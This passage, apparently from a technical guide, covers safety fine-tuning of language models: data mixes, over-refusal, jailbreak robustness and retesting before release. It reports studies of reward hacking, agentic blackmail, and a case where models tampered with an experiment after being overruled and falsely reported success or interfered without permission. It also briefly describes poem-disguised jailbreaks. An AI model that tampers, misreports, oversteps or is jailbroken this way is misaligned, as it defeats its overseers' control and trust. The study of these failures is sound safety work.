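Changing an existing association with documents seems harder than creating a new one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) wrote documents that present reward hacking, which means passing a test by exploiting its flaws, as a useful service to developers. They hoped that training a model on these documents would keep it from becoming misaligned in other ways if it later learned to hack. The model did come to approve of hacking, but after it learned to hack through RL, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained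 on the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports another disappointing result. The company trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. After reasoning training, the two copies performed similarly on most tests of chat behaviour and on tests with tools, though the copy trained on good behaviour did better on blackmail. OpenAI did no safety training afterwards, so the experiment did not combine the documents with demonstrations, which is the combination that worked best for Li and colleagues.

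Documents and reasons therefore seem most useful for clarifying what ambiguous examples mean. When demonstrations clearly contradict them, the model follows the demonstrations. A developer who adds constitutional documents still has to search the SFT data for examples that contradict them.

### When near-copies are the better choice

Kutasov and colleagues still consider training on close examples sensible for narrow problems, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Anthropic had proposed something similar in *Rapid Response* (2024), using a few examples to block each new class of jailbreak soon after someone detects it. Such a weakness may exist only because the training data never included the trick. Explaining the value of human life would be an indirect way to teach the model to recognize a harmful request written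 backwards.

CRAFT also uses training examples close to the failure, with new prompts modelled on the tasks a model does badly. Xue and colleagues' matched prompts did far better against excessive refusal than general instructions did. But those instructions weren't meant to teach reasons, so the result doesn't show how well distant examples with good explanations would have worked. Request-specific reasons inside refusals also helped, as did first-person statements of character in character training, but neither experiment compared near-copies with more distant examples.

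Near-copies are also quicker to make and easier to check. A reviewer can see at once whether an answer to a disguised request for a bomb recipe is right, whereas judging a page of advice about a power grid takes time and some expertise. A developer who only needs to fix the fault in the situation where it appears has little reason to go beyond near-copies.

### Telling a narrow fault from a wider one

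Suppose users discover that a model explains how to make a poison if they ask for it in the form of a poem. The developer can start by changing one feature of the request at a time. If the model refuses the same request in the form of a letter, a recipe or a film script, the fault is probably specific to poems, and training on poems paired with refusals should correct it. If the letter works too, the model may be bad at recognising harmful requests in any disguise, and training on poems would leave most of the problem in place. For an agent, the developer could vary its name, goal and tools. Sonnet 4 misbehaved under several names in three very different scenarios, which strongly suggested that the problem was broader than blackmail.

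A failure is also more likely to have a broad cause if results on other tests got worse at the same time. The assessment that found blackmail in the Claude 4 models also found that they had become more vulnerable to jailbreaks and harmful system prompts. Unlike a fault specific to blackmail, a single gap in safety training could explain all three problems.

Developers may be able to tell from the training data whether a fault is narrow. Murray and colleagues recommend treating odd behaviour as information about the structure of the data, and several of the faults they studied each came from a single cluster of examples. A developer who finds such a cluster, as with the iPhone 13, has good reason to think the fault is narrow. Failing to find one is less informative, because the fault may come from a gap in the data, which would leave no examples to find.

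The most direct check is to do a small training run on near-copies, then test the model on one set of cases that resembles the new examples and one that doesn't. If misbehaviour falls on both, the correction has carried over. If it falls only on the first, the training has probably left the underlying cause in place, as happened with Anthropic's near-copies. The developer needs to write the second test before any of the examples, since it is otherwise tempting to write examples that resemble it. Nobody has measured how reliable these checks are, and a fault can be narrow in some respects and wide in others.

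### How training on a test spoils it

A test is useful because its score indicates how a model behaves in situations the test doesn't include. Suppose a model does something harmful in 20% of test scenarios and in 20% of a wide range of other situations. Training on near-copies of the test might reduce these rates to 1% and 18%, while training on good advice might reduce them to 1% and 5%. The developer sees a test score of 1% in both cases and can't tell which correction to keep. Kutasov and colleagues consider near-copies risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Testing a model on XSTest after training it on XSTest's prompts has the same problem.

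Publishing a test can spoil it too, because later models may be pretrained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. By the middle of 2026, the scenario had lost much of its value as a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether a different way of prompting would reduce blackmail and corporate espionage, but none of the four models took the harmful action even with ordinary prompting, so the experiment could not show a reduction. One of the four was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies.

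New scenarios still expose related faults in models that pass the old ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) assigned models to a fictional research project in which they had objected to an experiment and a manager had overruled them. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a file so that the procedure had no effect and then reporting success. Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 0% on Anthropic's older agentic tests, never tampered secretly, but in 8 of 20 runs it interfered without permission and told the team. Open interference is a much milder fault than blackmail, and the researchers had refined the scenario against these two models in particular, so the rates can't be used to rank models.

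## Mixing the data and retesting the model

Many chat models have several faults at once, so a developer may need refusals, answers to harmless requests that look harmful, and style demonstrations for the same model. Training on each set in turn is risky because a later round can undo an earlier one, just as ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals. Developers usually combine the sets with a large number of general answers and train on everything together.

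Training then minimises a weighted sum of losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta), \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the average loss per token on examples of kind $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight of that kind. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on kind $j$ by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_j \approx -\eta \sum_k \lambda_k\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_j \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_k$$

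The product of two gradients is positive when the two kinds of example push the parameters in similar directions and negative when they push in opposing ones. Suppose a mix contains only refusals and agreeable chat. The refusal gradient's product with itself is 1, and its product with the chat gradient is −0.2. If refusals have a weight of 0.1 and chat has a weight of 0.9, the sum is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so the loss on refusals rises even though the model is training on them. If the refusal weight is 0.2, the sum is 0.04 and the loss falls. Real gradients change throughout training, so developers find workable weights mostly by trying several mixes.

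### Counting examples and counting tokens

The weight of refusals in the training loss depends on how the software averages the loss as well as on their share of the examples. Suppose a dataset has 100 refusals of 20 tokens each and 900 answers of 300 tokens each. Refusals are 10% of the examples but only about 0.7% of the response tokens (2,000 of 272,000). If the software averages the loss over all tokens, refusals have a weight of about 0.007. If it averages within each response and then across responses, their weight is 0.1, and a refusal token counts 15 times as much as an answer token. A proportion copied from someone else's recipe can therefore give refusals a very different weight in another training program.

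The difference matters most when the kinds of example vary widely in length and the developer wants to change a quality of the whole reply, such as its voice. It also matters when the developer replaces short refusals with careful partial answers. A hundred partial answers of 300 tokens each would make up 10% of the tokens, nearly fourteen times the refusals' share. If the new model seems more cautious, the cause may be this extra weight rather than the new content.

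Token counts matter less for the decision to refuse, which depends heavily on the first few words of the response. Every response has one first token, so in this example 10% of first tokens come from refusals, however long the other answers are.

More safety tokens don't reliably make a model safer. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven tasks, including mathematics and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. When they drew the safety examples at random from a dataset called Aegis, the average unsafe-response rate was 7.5%. When they chose the examples with the longest responses, the rate was 53.7%. They suggest that long responses add tokens without strengthening the signal to refuse. Some of the longest responses may also have been harmful answers, since complying usually takes more words than refusing.

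### How large the safety share should be

*Llama 2* (2023) describes the basic trade-off. As Meta added safety data, the model handled hostile prompts much better and stayed about as helpful. Even with all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of a set of borderline prompts.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta also trained on boundary examples, which it called borderline prompts. It trained models on different mixes of safety and helpfulness data and plotted the unsafe-response rate against the over-refusal rate for each mix. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety. The larger model was also better at telling borderline prompts from hostile ones, so it balanced the two rates better. Meta therefore used different mixes for different sizes, with a higher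 ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas. The tests were internal, so nobody outside Meta can reproduce the figures.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports a similar effect of model size in the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families. Training a model to reflect on a request's safety before refusing it reduced wrongful refusals more in the larger models. A further experiment on Llama 2 7B varied the proportion of safety examples that included this reflection from 0% to 100%. Wrongful refusals fell steadily as the proportion rose, with no loss of safety.

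How much extra refusals increase over-refusal also depends on how they are written. In *Refuse without Refusal*, adding bare apologies made over-refusal much worse, but adding refusals that gave a reason after the apology hardly changed it. When the number of refusals with reasons rose from 256 to 1,024, the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered fell only from 39% to 36%.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) varied the safety share of the SFT data from 0% to 60% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The paper's standard SFT set has 300,000 single-turn conversations, and its main models have 3 billion parameters. Jailbreak success fell sharply once the mix included some safety examples, but fell only modestly further beyond a 5% share. Larger shares had little effect on how well the models followed a written constitution or chose in moral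 dilemmas. The sweep didn't measure over-refusal, so it can't show whether the additional safety data increased it.

The 5% figure is not a general rule. It amounts to 15,000 examples in a set of 300,000, whereas the 3% that Bianchi and colleagues found useful was about 600. Meta's results also suggest that the right share depends on model size.

Pretraining shaped the models' choices in moral dilemmas. For some of the models, Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections added only about 0.55% to the number of tokens, yet the models that saw them from the start of pretraining made clearly better choices. Data that makes up a small share of the tokens can evidently have a large effect if it appears in enough different contexts.

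The quality of the safety data can matter more than its share of the training mix. The table shows average unsafe-response rates from the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which all used one safety example per 100 task examples.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
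| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by kind of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, refusals chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

DataRx compares the model's activations for its own response with its activations for the refusal in the dataset, and picks the prompts where the two differ most. This worked best, but keeping only genuine refusals and balancing them by category achieved much of the improvement for all three models. The random sample probably contained many poor examples. Safety got worse when the researchers raised the share of random BeaverTails data in a run on school mathematics. A developer whose safety data isn't working should read a sample of it before adding more.

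### Warmth training and safety

Style demonstrations can weaken a model's refusals even if none of them is about a dangerous topic. In most warm conversations, the assistant also does what the user wants, so a model trained on them may learn to comply more readily as well as to sound kinder.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) fine-tuned four models on EmpatheticDialogues, a public set of conversations about feelings. They then gave the models 300 harmful instructions and counted how many each model failed to refuse. The share not refused rose in three of the four models, from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5 7B.

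To look for a safer kind of warmth, they first sorted another collection of dialogues into ten groups by personality trait and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each group. The safest model came from the group with disagreeable users, who were sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure. For the main experiment, GPT-4o rewrote about 3,000 exchanges from a public collection of chats in three ways. The first made only the assistant's replies warmer, the second made only the users more disagreeable, and the third paired disagreeable users with warm replies that calmed the exchange. The table shows the share of the 300 harmful instructions that each model did not refuse.

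| Training conversations | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Warm replies | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Disagreeable users | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Disagreeable users, warm replies | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

Every model was safer after training on disagreeable users paired with warm replies than after training on warm replies alone. The pairing also left the models warmer than before training, whereas changing only the users made two of them colder. Warm replies alone reduced safety in SmolLM3 and Qwen but improved it in the other two models.

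The size of the benefit is uncertain. Only the difference for Llama meets the paper's corrected threshold for statistical significance. A second test used 265 prompts, many with tricks such as role-play and persuasion. On this test, the paired conversations did better than warm replies alone for three models but worse for Qwen (37.7% against 32.1%), although the paper's text says that all four improved.

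Cheung and Yang repeated the comparison with 1,000 mental health conversations. The paired version did better on both tests for all four models, but it didn't always prevent the damage. Qwen failed to refuse 51% of the harmful instructions before training, 74% after training on warm replies and 66% after training on the paired conversations. In the main experiment, the untrained Qwen had failed to refuse 40% on the same test, so small differences in these results mean little.

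The researchers suggest that their data separates warmth from compliance inside the model. But training on warm replies alone separated them almost as much, and slightly more in Qwen, so that separation can't be the whole explanation.

They also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and did not measure over-refusal. In one published conversation about a security tool, the model trained on paired conversations gave much the same general overview to five successive questions, though the first two were harmless. A developer who wants a warm persona should still include conversations in which the assistant kindly disagrees or declines, but should also test the trained model on harmless prompts.

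### The same tasks under six training objectives

When fine-tuning makes a model less safe, the new data is an obvious suspect, but the training objective can contribute as well. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models on harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and compared six objectives:

- ordinary SFT
- DPO
- conditional fine-tuning, which adds a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each prompt
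- inoculation prompting, which adds a request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request
- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss
- KL-regularised training, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions

After training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, models were about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks under each objective. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, vulnerability had risen most steeply under SFT and DPO. After training on 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 60.0% and a jailbreak success rate of 8.7% with ORPO, compared with an accuracy of 73.5% and a jailbreak success rate of 9.3% with inoculation prompting. Many developers would prefer inoculation prompting here because accuracy was much higher and the jailbreak rate only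 slightly higher.

The researchers also measured how often the models gave answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy on a personality test. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, these answers were clearly more common under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO and KL-regularised training caused no statistically significant change.

These results are weaker evidence on jailbreaks than on persona. Averaged over all training lengths, the methods' jailbreak success rates on engineering, law and cybersecurity all fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. On mathematics, KL-regularised training had the highest average jailbreak success rate. The methods also used different data. DPO and ORPO used unsafe responses as rejected examples, which may account for ORPO's lower vulnerability. KL-regularised training didn't use these examples,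 so its stable persona is better evidence that the training objective matters.

If a model's character deteriorates after training on correct mathematics answers, there may be nothing wrong with any of the examples, and searching for bad ones could waste a lot of time. The developer could first repeat the run with fewer steps or a KL penalty. If the model's character no longer deteriorates and it still learns the task, the data may not need to change.

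### Replay and automated repair

Replay means mixing some of the old training data into a new run so that the model keeps what it learned from that data. After Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, plainly worded harmful requests from JailbreakBench succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. When the run also included just 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate stayed at about 2%.

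*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) builds replay into a system that repairs small models after deployment. A language model groups the logged failures and separates those that training could correct from those with other causes, such as a badly designed prompt. It then writes new inputs to check that each weakness is real.

The training set for the repair usually contains:

- 40–60% correct answers, including corrected versions of the failures
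- 25–35% hard negatives, which resemble other inputs but need a different answer, much as boundary examples do
- 10–20% replay, if the model has been fine-tuned before

The system retrains from the base model each time instead of training the last version further. Each version therefore depends only on its own dataset, and the developer can undo a change by returning to the previous version. By default, the system accepts a new model only if it scores at least 96% on the evaluation set and gets no more than two previously correct answers wrong. The system improved or preserved performance in all seven simulated deployments, which had increasingly unreliable logs, while retraining on all the logged data without these checks lowered scores by up to 43 points. However, the evaluation set consists of the logged failures, and corrected versions of them also go into training, so some of the improvement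 could be memorisation.

In *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar loop to academic subjects. They extract concepts, relations and chains of reasoning from textbooks, and use them to write both the training data and the test. This lets them trace a wrong answer to a missing concept or to a failure to combine known ones. They then write new examples to address that gap, add replay data from topics the new examples don't cover, and retrain from the base model.

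All nine models improved on average over the 16 subjects, but some scores fell. Qwen3 14B gained 0.8 points overall but got worse in six subjects, dropping seven points in astronomy. Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points below the base model on part of C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam, although the paper describes general abilities as fully preserved. The retest reused the questions whose wrong answers had guided the new examples, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on new questions.

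Both systems correct task errors, and neither paper tests the method on refusals or persona. The correct answer to an astronomy question doesn't depend on what else the model learns, but making a model more cautious can stop it from answering harmful requests and also cause it to refuse harmless ones, so the retest has to include both kinds of request.

### Retesting before release

The prompts that revealed the fault are useful for writing examples and comparing mixes, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model. If a developer tries ten mixes and picks the one with the best score, that score probably overstates the mix's performance a little, because the mix was partly selected by chance. A separate set of prompts, written without reference to the training examples and left unused until the mix is final, gives a fairer result. It should include harmful and harmless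 prompts on the same subjects, such as boundary pairs. If the mix contains style demonstrations, the set also needs long conversations on subjects the demonstrations don't cover.

The release rule should set a separate limit for each measure. If $m_j$ is an error rate, such as the over-refusal rate or the unsafe-response rate, the developer releases the new model only if

$$m_j^{\text{new}} - m_j^{\text{old}} \le \epsilon_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

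The invented Model A wrongly refused 90 of 1,000 harmless prompts and answered 10 of 1,000 harmful ones unsafely. If a mix with more boundary examples changed these numbers to 40 and 30, accuracy would rise from 95% to 96.5%, but unsafe answers would triple. A rule based on accuracy would allow the release, while a rule that limited any increase in the unsafe-response rate to half a percentage point would block it.

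Pioneer Agent's limit of two new errors would be difficult to apply to refusals, because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. If chance alone changed the outcome for 1% of 1,000 prompts, an unchanged model would show about five new errors and five new successes, so it is better to compare rates over repeated samples. A developer also needs about 1,100 separate harmful prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe responses from 2% to 4%. Even if a model gives no unsafe answers to 500 prompts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, so for the most dangerous subjects one confirmed failure may be enough reason to stop.

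If the new version fails, the developer can go back to the previous dataset and use the failed prompts to diagnose the problem. Those prompts are then no longer an independent test, so the next version needs new ones.
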